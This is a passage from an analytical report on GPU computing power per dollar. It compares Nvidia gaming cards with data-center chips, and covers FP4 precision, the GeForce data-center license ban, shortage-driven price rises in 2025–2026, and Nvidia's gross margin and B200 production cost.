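On the other side, Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that lower precision makes results less accurate, and that converting numbers to shorter formats takes extra work and often has to be adapted to the data and application. Some parts of a model may also need to stay in a longer format. If a share f of the operations runs four times as fast and the rest runs at the old speed, the overall speedup is

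1 / ((1 − f) + f/4)

With 80% of the operations in FP4, the speedup is 2.5 rather than 4. If the FP4 model also needed 10% more operations to reach the same quality, the speedup would fall to about 2.3.

The case for FP4 is stronger for running models than for training them. In its 2026 comparison of Rubin and the B200, Nvidia assumed that both would run Kimi K2-Thinking, a large language model, in Nvidia's version of FP4. It projected ten times as much output from Rubin, but it used sparse arithmetic for Rubin and dense arithmetic for the B200. Because this is a forecast by the seller, it is better evidence of which format Nvidia expects customers to use than of how much they will gain. Memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, also often limits how fast a model runs. In that case, 4-bit weights help because the chip has less data to read, even if it converts them to 16 bits before multiplying.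 FLOP/s per dollar does not capture this benefit.

Epoch AI noted in a 2023 study that developers often used higher precision for training because low precision could make models less accurate. Nvidia now promotes FP4 for training as well. It lists a separate FP4 training speed for Rubin of 35,000 TFLOP/s, without sparsity, and projects that training a model like DeepSeek-R1 could take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s.

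*Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) used FP4 for the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights, and estimated that this made the pass more than 1.7 times as fast as with BF16. Simply replacing BF16 with a 4-bit format made models significantly worse, but random rounding and a transformation that spreads out extreme values removed most of the degradation in models with up to 6.7 billion weights. If FP4 made the B200 1.7 times as useful as its 16-bit speed suggests, the B200's gain over the P100 would be about 50-fold per dollar. The gain is 29-fold counting only 16-bit operations and 118-fold counting FP4 operations in full.

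## Consumer gaming GPUs compared with data-center chips

At launch prices, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2025 offered about 25 times as much FP32 speed per dollar as its B200 data-center chip, but only 1.7 times as much speed per dollar for 16-bit matrix multiplication. FP32 speed per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years on gaming cards since 2006, compared with every four and a half years on the ordinary cores of Nvidia's data-center chips.

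### Gaming cards since 2006

The table lists the top cards from GeForce, Nvidia's gaming brand, with the prices Nvidia announced. The last column uses 2024 dollars. The speeds of the first two cards leave out the extra multipliers, as with the early Tesla cards.

| Card | On sale | Launch price | Price in 2024 dollars | FP32, TFLOP/s | FP32, GFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 | $599 | $932 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
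| GTX 280 | June 2008 | $649 | $946 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | $499 | $718 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| GTX 780 Ti | November 2013 | $699 | $941 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | $699 | $895 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 | $1,248 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | $1,817 | 35.6 | 19.6 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | $1,714 | 82.6 | 48.2 |
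| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | $1,947 | 104.8 | 53.8 |

The RTX 5090 has no successor yet. A leaker predicts that the next generation will not arrive before 2028 (Ahmed 2026, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*).

From the first card to the last, speed rose about 300-fold and the price in constant dollars doubled, so speed per dollar rose 145-fold in just over 18 years. It grew 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. A least-squares line through all nine cards gives a doubling time of 2.6 years. Epoch AI's 2022 study found almost the same doubling time for its 470 GPUs, many of which were probably gaming cards.

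Speed per dollar doubled every 2.0 years from the 8800 GTX to the GTX 1080 Ti, but only every 3.8 years from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 5090. Cheaper cards slowed too. The RTX 5070 Ti, which Nvidia announced at $749 in 2025, has about 44 TFLOP/s, or 60 GFLOP/s per dollar, which is a doubling every 3.5 years since the $699 GTX 1080 Ti. Nvidia's top gaming cards have become luxury products, with the RTX 5090 costing almost three times as much as the GTX 1080 Ti, but this may explain only part of the slowdown.

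The slower growth since 2017 was also uneven. The RTX 2080 Ti offered 15% less FP32 speed per dollar than the GTX 1080 Ti. Its chip had 58% more transistors but was only 19% faster at FP32, because Nvidia used many of the transistors for tensor cores and for ray tracing, a method of simulating light. The RTX 3090 made up for this decline, partly by doubling the number of FP32 units in each processor block from 64 to 128.

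The RTX 4090 brought the largest recent gain. It was 2.3 times as fast as the RTX 3090 and cost slightly less after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia had moved from Samsung's 8-nanometer process to TSMC's 4-nanometer process and fitted 2.7 times as many transistors on a slightly smaller chip. The RTX 5090 uses the same TSMC process, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* reports that its FP32 speed rose by only 27%, on a chip about 22% larger. Because the price also rose, speed per dollar improved by just 12%.

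### How the gap changes with the number format

The next table pairs each gaming card with a data-center chip from about the same time. The second column divides the data-center chip's price by the gaming card's, in constant dollars, using the midpoint of the data-center chip's price range. The other columns divide the gaming card's speed per dollar by the data-center chip's, so a number below 1 means the data-center chip was the better value.

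| Pair | Price ratio | FP32 | 16-bit matrix | FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti and P100 | 9 | 12 | – | 0.7 |
| RTX 3090 and A100 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| RTX 4090 and H100 | 19 | 24 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| RTX 5090 and B200 | 18 | 25 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

All four gaming cards are faster in FP32 than their data-center counterparts, even before accounting for price. In 2007, the Tesla C870 was largely a GeForce 8800 at 2.5 times the price, so the gap in FP32 speed per dollar was about 2.4-fold. The gap has since grown tenfold because Nvidia devoted more of each new data-center chip to tensor cores while raising the price.

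The B200 costs 18 times as much as the RTX 5090 and is almost 11 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The gaming card's lead in computing power per dollar is therefore 1.7-fold in this format, compared with 25-fold in FP32. The lead shrinks 15-fold because the B200's tensor cores are 30 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as its ordinary cores are in FP32, while the RTX 5090's are only twice as fast.

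The RTX 5090 offers 1.4 to 1.9 times as much 16-bit matrix speed per dollar as the B200, depending on the B200's uncertain price. This assumes that the buyer can get an RTX 5090 at its launch price. At about $3,300, the card would offer no more speed per dollar than a B200.

The GTX 1080 Ti and the P100 have no tensor cores, so the table gives no 16-bit figure for them. On ordinary cores, the comparison depends on how a program uses the gaming card. The P100 ran FP16 at twice its FP32 speed, but the GTX 1080 Ti ran it at one sixty-fourth, or just 0.18 TFLOP/s. Measured strictly in FP16, the P100 was about 11 times as good per dollar. In practice a programmer would convert the numbers to FP32 on the gaming card, which was then almost six times as good as the P100 in FP16. (This suggests that some of the FP16 speeds that Epoch AI's 2022 study discarded as probable errors were correct.)

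The gap widens again at the lowest precision. The RTX 5090 reaches 1,676 TFLOP/s in dense FP4, 3.3 times as much per dollar as the B200. The gaming card is therefore a much cheaper source of computing power for someone who only wants to run a small model at that precision.

Nvidia's advertising obscures these differences. Nvidia advertised the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. That is its FP4 speed with sparsity, which is 16 times its dense 16-bit speed with the more accurate kind of addition described below. The corresponding figure for the RTX 4090, which does not support FP4, is 1,321 in FP8. The RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090 in every tensor core format that both cards support, but the advertised figures suggest that it is 2.5 times as fast.

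### Reduced rates on gaming cards

A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total, a step called accumulation. Even when the inputs are in FP16, the total can be in FP16 or FP32, and the choice affects accuracy. FP16 has 11 significant bits, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. If a program repeatedly adds 1 to an FP16 total, the total stops increasing at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. An FP32 total stops increasing at about 16.8 million. One output of a neural network layer can be the sum of thousands of products, so developers usually want FP32 accumulation for training. Nvidia has supported it since its first tensor cores.

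GeForce cards perform this operation at half speed. In its description of the RTX 5090's design, Nvidia lists these dense FP16 speeds for the last three flagships:

| Card | FP16 accumulation, TFLOP/s | FP32 accumulation, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 142.3 | 71.2 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 165.2 |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 209.5 |

Using the first column would double the gaming cards' apparent lead in 16-bit speed per dollar, and the RTX 5090 would appear to offer 3.3 times as much as the B200.

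Because of the lower rate, a GeForce tensor core does no more of this operation per clock tick than the first tensor cores, in the V100, did in 2017. Dividing the RTX 5090's 209.5 TFLOP/s by its 680 tensor cores and 2.407 billion clock ticks per second gives 128 FLOP per core per tick, the same as for the V100. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 also come out at 128, so all of the speedup since the RTX 3090 has come from more tensor cores and faster clocks. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, only 16 more than the RTX 4090, and runs at a lower clock speed, but it is six times as fast at this operation.

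The halved rate looks like a product decision rather than a limit of the circuits. With FP32 accumulation, the RTX 5090's speed doubles from 16-bit to FP8, as expected, but quadruples from FP8 to FP4, so Nvidia evidently does not halve the FP4 rate. Nvidia can also cap a chip's matrix speed without removing cores. The RTX 5090 D, its version for China, has the same number of cores and the same clock speed as the RTX 5090 but a 29% lower sparse FP4 speed.

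Nvidia restricted FP64 on gaming cards much earlier. Its $999 GTX Titan and $699 GTX 780 Ti, both from 2013, used the same chip design, but the Titan reached about 1.5 TFLOP/s in FP64 and the GTX 780 Ti only 0.2. Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres* describes the FP64 limits on consumer cards as artificial and says they were long the main difference between Nvidia's product lines. But recent GeForce chips are built with few FP64 units and run FP64 at one sixty-fourth of the FP32 rate. Even so, the RTX 5090 reaches 1.6 TFLOP/s in FP64, more than the far more expensive GB300.

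*Computing* also explains that this barrier stopped working because machine learning does not need FP64. Cards that were unattractive for scientific simulation became useful to data centers, and some operators filled rooms with them.

### What the higher price buys

Data-center chips have far more memory than gaming GPUs, but each gigabyte costs more. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, and the GB300 has 288 GB. Nine RTX 5090s also have 288 GB and cost about $18,000 at launch prices, compared with $38,000 to $49,000 for one GB300. Together they can read 16 TB per second from memory, twice as much as the GB300, and their combined 16-bit matrix speed is only a quarter lower. Data-center buyers pay the higher price to have all the memory beside one processor.

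Fast links between chips matter for the same reason. Nvidia's NVLink lets a B200 send about 900 GB per second to other GPUs. In the RTX 30 series, only the RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti had NVLink, and Nvidia dropped it from GeForce cards with the RTX 40 series. An RTX 5090 must use PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards, which carries about 64 GB per second in each direction.

Error-correcting memory, which Nvidia's data-center cards have had since 2010, repairs bits that flip by accident. A flipped bit rarely matters in a game, but such errors have many more chances to do damage in a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks.

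The price of a data-center chip also includes support. In The Register's *Nvidia* (2018), an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's Tesla products came with a three-year warranty that covers data-center work, technical support for businesses, a guaranteed supply and a longer product life. A company that runs thousands of identical servers may value the last two highly because it needs to buy matching replacements years later.

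### A model that fits and one that does not

For running a language model with 12 billion weights, the RTX 5090 gaming card is better value than the GB300. In a 16-bit format, the model takes up 24 GB, which leaves 8 GB of the RTX 5090's memory for working data. To generate text for one user, the card has to read every weight for each new token, or piece of a word. At 1,792 GB per second, it can do this at most 75 times a second. A GB300 can do it 333 times a second but costs about 22 times as much. When many users share the model, arithmetic becomes the limit instead, and the RTX 5090 has 1.8 times the GB300's 16-bit matrix speed per dollar.

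A common method of training a model with 70 billion weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which indicates how to adjust it) and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That comes to 1,120 GB, which would fill the memory of 35 RTX 5090s. Four GB300s could hold it with 32 GB to spare.

Suppose that a developer uses 40 RTX 5090s, eight to a server, and trains on 100,000 tokens at a time. Running the model takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and training takes three times as much:

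6 × 70 × 10^9 × 100,000 = 4.2 × 10^16 FLOP

The 40 cards have a combined peak of 8,380 TFLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the arithmetic takes 12.5 seconds. But no card can hold the whole model, so in one widely used scheme each card stores a fraction of it and fetches the rest when needed. Each card receives the weights twice and exchanges the gradients once, for a total of about 410 GB. This takes 6.4 seconds over PCI Express at full speed and would take about half a second over NVLink.

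If the software cannot move data and calculate at the same time, the gaming cards spend a third of their time waiting, which cancels most of their 1.8-fold advantage per dollar. Good software can hide some of this delay, but the data also has to travel between five servers, usually over a network slower than PCI Express. Larger batches of tokens would help because they add arithmetic without adding much communication, but they need more memory for intermediate results.

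The lower price per FLOP of gaming GPUs is most useful when a model fits on one card or when cards can work on separate tasks, and least useful for training the largest models.

### The ban on data-center use

Nvidia also uses a software license to keep the two markets apart. Around the end of 2017, it added a clause to the license for its GeForce and Titan drivers, the software that lets a computer use the card. Under the clause, the drivers are "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, the work done by cryptocurrency miners. The restriction applies only to the drivers, which Nvidia licenses rather than sells. Owners may use the card itself however they like, but The Register observed that it cannot reach its full potential without Nvidia's driver.

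The ban remains in the current Nvidia driver license, dated February 25, 2025, which applies it to GeForce and Titan software and no longer contains the blockchain exception. The license also forbids commercial hosting with the software except where expressly permitted, which affects companies that want to rent out gaming cards.

Neither version defines a data center, as Lambda's *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* pointed out at the time. Asked for a definition, Nvidia told The Register that data centers are typically larger deployments, often in multi-server racks, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. It said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial and research uses below that scale, and that it would work with users who broke the terms.

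Nvidia justified the clause by saying that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat, hardware and software demands of machines that run around the clock in stacked racks, and that the restriction would discourage misuse.

Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reported that many people thought the ban was meant to make customers buy the similar but more expensive Tesla line. This would be price discrimination, in which a seller charges buyers different prices for similar goods according to what each will pay. It fails if the buyers who would pay more can buy the cheaper version. TechRadar's *Here's where Nvidia doesn't want you to run its GeForce GPUs* similarly argued that Nvidia could not raise GeForce prices without hurting its consumer business and so changed the license instead.

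At the time, the GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 and the V100 more than $9,000. In FP64 the V100 was about 20 times as fast at 13 times the price, so scientists who needed that format had good reason to buy it. In FP32 the gaming card offered about nine times as much speed per dollar. The V100's tensor cores were 11 times as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti was in FP32, which did not quite make up for the difference in price. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of its data did not need the Tesla cards' precision, and objected that the new terms exposed researchers to legal threats. Fortune (2018) also said academic research could suffer, though Nvidia replied that most academic projects were too small to count as data centers.

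On December 7, 2017, within about a month of the license change, Nvidia increased the overlap between its consumer and data-center products by releasing the Titan V. This $2,999 card had the V100's chip and around nine-tenths of its matrix speed, but less memory. The timing does not prove that one led to the other. But without the ban on data-center use, many data centers could have bought most of the V100's matrix speed for less than a third of its price.

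The blockchain exception is the strongest evidence against a purely technical explanation. Miners also ran cards day and night in crowded racks, so a rule meant to protect the hardware should have covered them too. One commenter quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers* suggested that Nvidia exempted miners because it faced competition for their business but had a monopoly in machine learning. Some customers would choose a data-center card for Nvidia's warranty and support, but that does not explain why Nvidia forbids others from using a gaming card at their own risk.

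Production cost does not explain the price gap either. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, less than a fifth of its selling price. Nvidia's technical reasons may still be sincere, because cards built for desktop cases do cause cooling problems in dense racks. But for the buyers who would pay most, the reduced rates, missing links and license all make the cheap card a poor substitute for a data-center chip. Nvidia offers a middle option by also using the RTX 5090's chip design, the GB202, in its RTX PRO line of professional cards.

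## How shortages have moved prices away from launch prices

On November 15, 2026, the cheapest RTX 5090 at the US retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. That is 3.3 times the card's launch price of $1,999, so each dollar bought 70% less speed than at the launch price. Most trend estimates miss such changes because they give each chip a single price, usually from around its launch. The main exceptions are AI Impacts' retail series and, for the H100 alone, Epoch AI's sales-based series.

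If FLOP/s per dollar normally doubles every 2.5 years, a change in price can be converted into years of progress:

years lost = 2.5 × log₂(street price / launch price)

Buyers lose 2.5 years of improvement in computing power per dollar when the street price is twice the launch price, and four months when it is 10% above the launch price. A negative result means that buyers get more computing power per dollar than the launch price suggests. Adjusting for general inflation, which the formula ignores, would reduce the loss by about a month for each year since launch.

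### Mining and the pandemic

When there is no shortage, chips tend to get cheaper as they age. In 2020, The Next Platform found prices 47% below Microway's earlier listing for the P100 module and 30% below it for the V100 module. These discounts raised computing power per dollar by as much as 2.3 and 1.3 years of improvement at the usual rate.

Cryptocurrency miners interrupted this pattern for gaming cards in 2017 and early 2018, but this barely changed the long-run trend in AI Impacts' retail series.

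A larger shortage followed from 2020 to 2022. Miners of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, competed with gamers for cards during the pandemic, while chip factories were already full. In 2021, many cards resold for around twice their launch prices or more. At twice its launch price, an RTX 3090 offered about 10 GFLOP/s per 2024 dollar in FP32, less than the GTX 1080 Ti had offered at launch four years earlier. Prices fell in 2022 as mining became less profitable, and Ethereum stopped using GPUs that September.

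### The scramble for H100s

The next shortage affected data-center chips, as AI companies began competing for H100s in 2023. The price of new H100s barely reflected the shortage. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that retail prices stayed between $25,000 and $40,000 from mid-2024 to early 2026, while prices for used and refurbished H100s reached as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and then dropped sharply. Buyers paid more for used chips than new ones because the used ones were available immediately.

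At $50,000, an H100 cost 1.6 times the midpoint of its estimated launch price range, which is equivalent to losing 1.8 years of improvement in computing power per dollar. By early 2026, a used server with eight H100s cost $150,000 to $180,000, or about $19,000 to $22,500 per GPU. SemiAnalysis had estimated in May 2023 that a new one cost $34,000 per GPU, so a buyer who waited gained the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.1 years of improvement.

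In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chip thus provided about 20 GFLOP/s per dollar when its price peaked. Less than two years later, it provided 44 to 53 GFLOP/s per dollar, even with the cost of the server included. This improvement is larger than that from the H100 to the B200 at launch prices.

### Gaming cards in 2025 and 2026

The RTX 50 series was scarce from the start. In March 2025, about two months after launch, TechPowerUp reported that the price of one RTX 5080 had risen from $999 to $1,264, equivalent to losing 10 months of improvement in computing power per dollar at the usual rate. By November 2025, most models cost about the same as at launch or slightly less. The RTX 5070 had fallen from $549 to $480, equivalent to gaining half a year of improvement.

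The hardware publication TechSpot (2026) has tracked prices in ten countries since then, recording the price of the cheapest new card in stock for each model. Across 14 models, prices rose 15% on average between November 2025 and February 2026. After a few months of smaller changes, they rose another 15% between July and August. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a total increase of 35% over the three months to October, which cancels slightly more than a year of progress in computing power per dollar.

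The RTX 5090's price has risen the most. The table uses TechSpot's US prices, except for the launch price and the November 2026 price from Newegg. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Date | Price | Multiple of launch price | FP32, GFLOP/s per dollar | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | 1.0 | 52 | 0 |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 1.3 | 42 | 0.8 |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | 1.8 | 30 | 2.0 |
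| July 2026 | $3,980 | 2.0 | 26 | 2.5 |
| August 2026 | $4,900 | 2.5 | 21 | 3.2 |
| November 2026 | $6,599 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.3 |

These prices are approximate because sources differ. For August 2026, Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, lists the RTX 5090 at $4,288, while Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) gives a median of about $4,700. The gap between the lowest and highest of the three August figures equals half a year of progress. In September, the card disappeared from US online stores, leaving almost no retail prices to record, and third-party sellers asked up to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. A sale at that price would have meant a loss of 5.6 years of progress, but buyers may not have paid that much.

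Other cards rose less. In August, the US price of AMD's RX 9070 was 15% above launch, a loss of half a year of progress in computing power per dollar, while the RTX 5070 was 46% above, a loss of 1.4 years. TechSpot found that the market as a whole, excluding the RTX 5090, was 28% above launch prices. If those cards followed the general increase after August, they were about 50% above launch by October, a loss of 1.5 years. Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* that the RTX 5080 had reached $2,000, twice its launch price, by the end of October.

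Used cards became more expensive too. Murtaza (2026) reports in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* that used prices for the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX both rose 27% in six weeks. The RX 7900 XTX had the highest FP32 speed per dollar in Epoch AI's 2023 study.

### Memory, tariffs and scarcity

Memory became much more expensive from late 2025 because AI data centers were buying so much of it. TechSpot had estimated that a tripling in the price of GDDR7, the memory in the RTX 50 series, would add at least $250 to the price of a 16 GB Nvidia card and about $200 to a 12 GB card. The actual US increases by August 2026 were close to those estimates, at about $300 for the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and 5070 Ti and $250 for the 12 GB RTX 5070. Two 8 GB cards rose by $120 to $150.

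But memory cannot fully explain the price increases for the most expensive cards. The RTX 5080 also has 16 GB, and its price was up by $550. At $300 for every 16 GB, the RTX 5090's 32 GB would account for $600 of its $2,900 increase. Most of the rest probably reflects scarcity. TechSpot reported in February that supply of the RTX 5090 was extremely limited, and later attributed the card's price largely to its usefulness for AI.

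Tariffs seem to have mattered less than memory or scarcity. Philpot cites estimates that US tariff policy in 2025 put 20% to 40% upward pressure on the prices of some GPUs and servers. If sellers had passed all of that on, buyers would have lost 0.7 to 1.2 years of progress in computing power per dollar. But tariffs on US imports should raise prices mainly in the United States, and TechSpot's data show no consistent US premium. In August 2026, the RTX 5090 was 145% above its launch price in the US and 136% above it across all ten countries. The RTX 5080 rose noticeably more in the US, but the RTX 5070 Ti rose slightly less. Tariffs could still have raised some launch prices, which this comparison would not show.

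### Data-center chips in 2026

Prices of new data-center chips have not risen nearly as much since launch as the RTX 5090's. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a vendor's guide updated in October 2026, gives $27,000 to $40,000 for an H100 and $30,000 to $50,000 for a B200. Elsewhere, IntuitionLabs gives a lower H100 range of $25,000 to $31,000 for August. These are third-party quotes rather than records of sales, but they suggest that the B200 costs about 12% more than at launch, which cancels five months of improvement in computing power per dollar. The H100 is hardly cheaper than it was four years ago.

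As a result, the B200 now provides 1.4 to 2.4 times as much speed per dollar as the RTX 5090 in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. At launch prices, the RTX 5090 provided 1.7 times as much as the B200.

The shortage is easier to see in rental prices. According to Philpot, renting an H100 cost $7 to $10 an hour in 2023 and $2 to $4 by late 2025. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, although most observers had expected rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. By October 10, the data firm Silicon Data's index for the H100 was $2.82 an hour, up from an earlier $2.37. The chip would normally be getting cheaper, and the 19% increase is equivalent to losing about seven months of progress.

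Published rental rates can also be far from what large customers pay. *What does a B300 cost?* (computedesk, 2026) found that private deals for the B200 averaged $3.82 an hour in April, 27% below the listed rate. A discount of that size equals 1.1 years of improvement in computing power per dollar. Private deals for the B300 averaged $4.03, 22% below the listed rate, and which of the two chips was more expensive had changed four times in two months. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an attempt to correct for private discounts by combining public prices with surveys of contracts.

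### Whether the newest chips are still cheaper per FLOP

The next table divides the speed per dollar of a Blackwell chip by that of an H100, so a number below 1 means the H100 is the better value. The middle column compares 16-bit speeds, and the last column compares each chip in its fastest format, FP4 for Blackwell and FP8 for the H100. The third row uses the asking prices from Hashrate Index given earlier, and the last row uses Philpot's figure of about $500,000 for a new B300 server.

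| Comparison | 16-bit | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and H100, both new, at launch prices | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B200 and H100, both new, October 2026 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| B300 and H100 servers, both new, 2026 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| B200 and H100, both rented, October 2026 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| B300 and H100, both rented, October 2026 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| New B300 server and used H100 server, early 2026 | 0.7–0.8 | 2.0–2.5 |

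Blackwell is no longer clearly cheaper than its predecessor for 16-bit work unless the buyer insists on new hardware. It still provides at least twice as much computing power per dollar for work that can use FP4.

Competition can keep rental prices per FLOP similar across chip generations even when the technology is improving quickly. Customers who mainly care about how much computing they get will not pay much more per FLOP for one chip than for another, so owners of older chips have to charge less per hour. Blackwell's similar rental price per FLOP therefore does not mean it brought no progress. A fall in the price of computing over time is a better sign of progress, and the H100's rent fell rapidly until late 2025, then began to rise.

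At $6,599, the RTX 5090 gaming card offers less computing power per dollar than the RTX 4090 and RTX 3090 did at launch. It provides about 17 GFLOP/s of FP32 per 2024 dollar, assuming 3% annual inflation since 2024, compared with 48 for the RTX 4090 in 2022 and 20 for the RTX 3090 in 2020.

### The effect on the long trend

Temporary shortages have little effect on a trend line that covers two decades. If FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for 20 years, but a shortage raised the price of every card by 50% in the final year, a least-squares line through evenly spaced data would give a doubling time of 2.55 years. A shortage in the middle of the period would affect the doubling time even less, because it would lower the line but barely change its slope.

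Shortage prices have a much larger effect on estimates that cover a short period or compare only two chips. Replacing only the RTX 5090's launch price with its November 2026 price lengthens the doubling time for the nine top gaming cards since 2006 from 2.6 to 2.9 years. When only the first and last cards are compared, using the November price and counting time up to that month lengthens the doubling time from 2.5 to 3.6 years. From the GTX 1080 Ti in 2017 to the RTX 5090 at its November 2026 price, FP32 speed per dollar rose only about 30% in almost ten years.

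The RTX 5090 is the most extreme case, and its price may fall as earlier shortage prices did. The shortages that ended in 2018 and 2022 moved individual prices away from the long-term trend without changing the trend itself. The current shortage would change it if high prices carried over into the launch prices of new generations, which may already be happening. In August 2026, some of Nvidia's largest customers learned that servers shipped from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15% more, at a time of soaring memory costs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the increase applies to both Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell systems. A 15% increase would cancel half a year of the improvement in computing power per dollar that Rubin would otherwise bring.

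## Production cost and Nvidia's gross margin

A B200 sells for about five times what Nvidia pays to have it made. Its price therefore depends heavily on Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Rising margins have lengthened the doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar since 2007 by only two or three months, but changes in margin can matter much more from one chip generation to the next. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit speed per dollar of production cost hardly changed. Buyers got twice as much speed per dollar mainly because Nvidia took a smaller margin on each chip.

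### How cost and margin combine

If a chip costs C to produce and the seller's gross margin is m, the price P is

P = C / (1 − m)

Dividing the chip's speed F by this price gives the buyer's FLOP/s per dollar:

F / P = (F / C) × (1 − m)

The first factor, F/C, is the speed per dollar of production cost. It depends on the design, the manufacturing process and the prices of components. The second factor, 1 − m, is the share of the buyer's dollar that pays for production.

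Suppose a chip costs $4,000 to make. It sells for $10,000 at a gross margin of 60% and for $16,000 at 75%. At the higher margin, the buyer gets 37.5% less speed per dollar from the same chip, because 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. At the usual doubling time of 2.5 years, this is equivalent to losing 2.5 × log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 1.7, years of progress.

A given change in gross margin affects speed per dollar more when the margin is already high. If production cost stays the same, raising the margin from 30% to 45% would cut the buyer's speed per dollar by 21%, while raising it from 80% to 95% would cut it by 75%. High margins also magnify changes in production cost, since a seller who keeps a 75% margin adds $4 to the price for every extra dollar of cost.

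### Nvidia's margin since fiscal 2007

The table gives Nvidia's company-wide gross margins from its annual results, rounded to whole percentages. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025.

| Fiscal year | Gross margin | Fiscal year | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 42% | 2017 | 59% |
| 2008 | 46% | 2018 | 60% |
| 2009 | 34% | 2019 | 61% |
| 2010 | 35% | 2020 | 62% |
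| 2011 | 40% | 2021 | 62% |
| 2012 | 51% | 2022 | 65% |
| 2013 | 52% | 2023 | 57% |
| 2014 | 55% | 2024 | 73% |
| 2015 | 56% | 2025 | 75% |
| 2016 | 56% | 2026 | 71% |

The margin has since returned to its peak. Nvidia reported 74.9% and 75.0% for the first two quarters of fiscal 2027 (Nvidia, 2026) and 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026.

Unusual charges contributed to all three clear dips in Nvidia's gross margin, in fiscal 2009, 2023 and 2026. In fiscal 2009, during a recession, Nvidia took a charge for replacing faulty laptop chips. In fiscal 2023, it wrote down unsold inventory after demand for gaming cards fell.

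The fiscal 2026 charge was for the H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. In April 2025 the US government restricted H20 exports too, leaving Nvidia with chips it could not sell and components it had committed to buy. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, which reduced its margin for that quarter from about 71% to 60.5%. It reversed $180 million of the charge in the following quarter. Without the charge, the margin for the whole of fiscal 2026 would have been about 73%.

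Such charges lower the reported margin without reducing chip prices, so any analysis that uses the margin to explain prices needs to exclude them.

### What a B200 costs to make

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The table below shows its cost breakdown, and the last row is the total minus the other rows.

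| Component | Cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $500 |

The logic dies, which do all the arithmetic, account for about 14% of the cost. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, charges $17,000 for a 12-inch silicon wafer. A wafer has room for about 62 dies of this size. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $460, and a pair costs a little over $900.

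The memory cost is simpler to calculate. The B200 has 192 GB of HBM, which Epoch AI prices at about $15 per GB.

Packaging joins the dies and memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. Epoch AI could not find a price for this step, so it estimated how much of TSMC's packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided that by the number of Blackwell chips. If a finished package fails its test, Nvidia loses the dies and memory inside it, which together cost about $3,800. At a success rate of 80%, Nvidia needs 1.25 sets of parts for every working chip, which adds $950 to the cost of each one. At 90%, it adds about $420. The success rate is one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, and the loss could plausibly range from $420 to $1,700 per chip.

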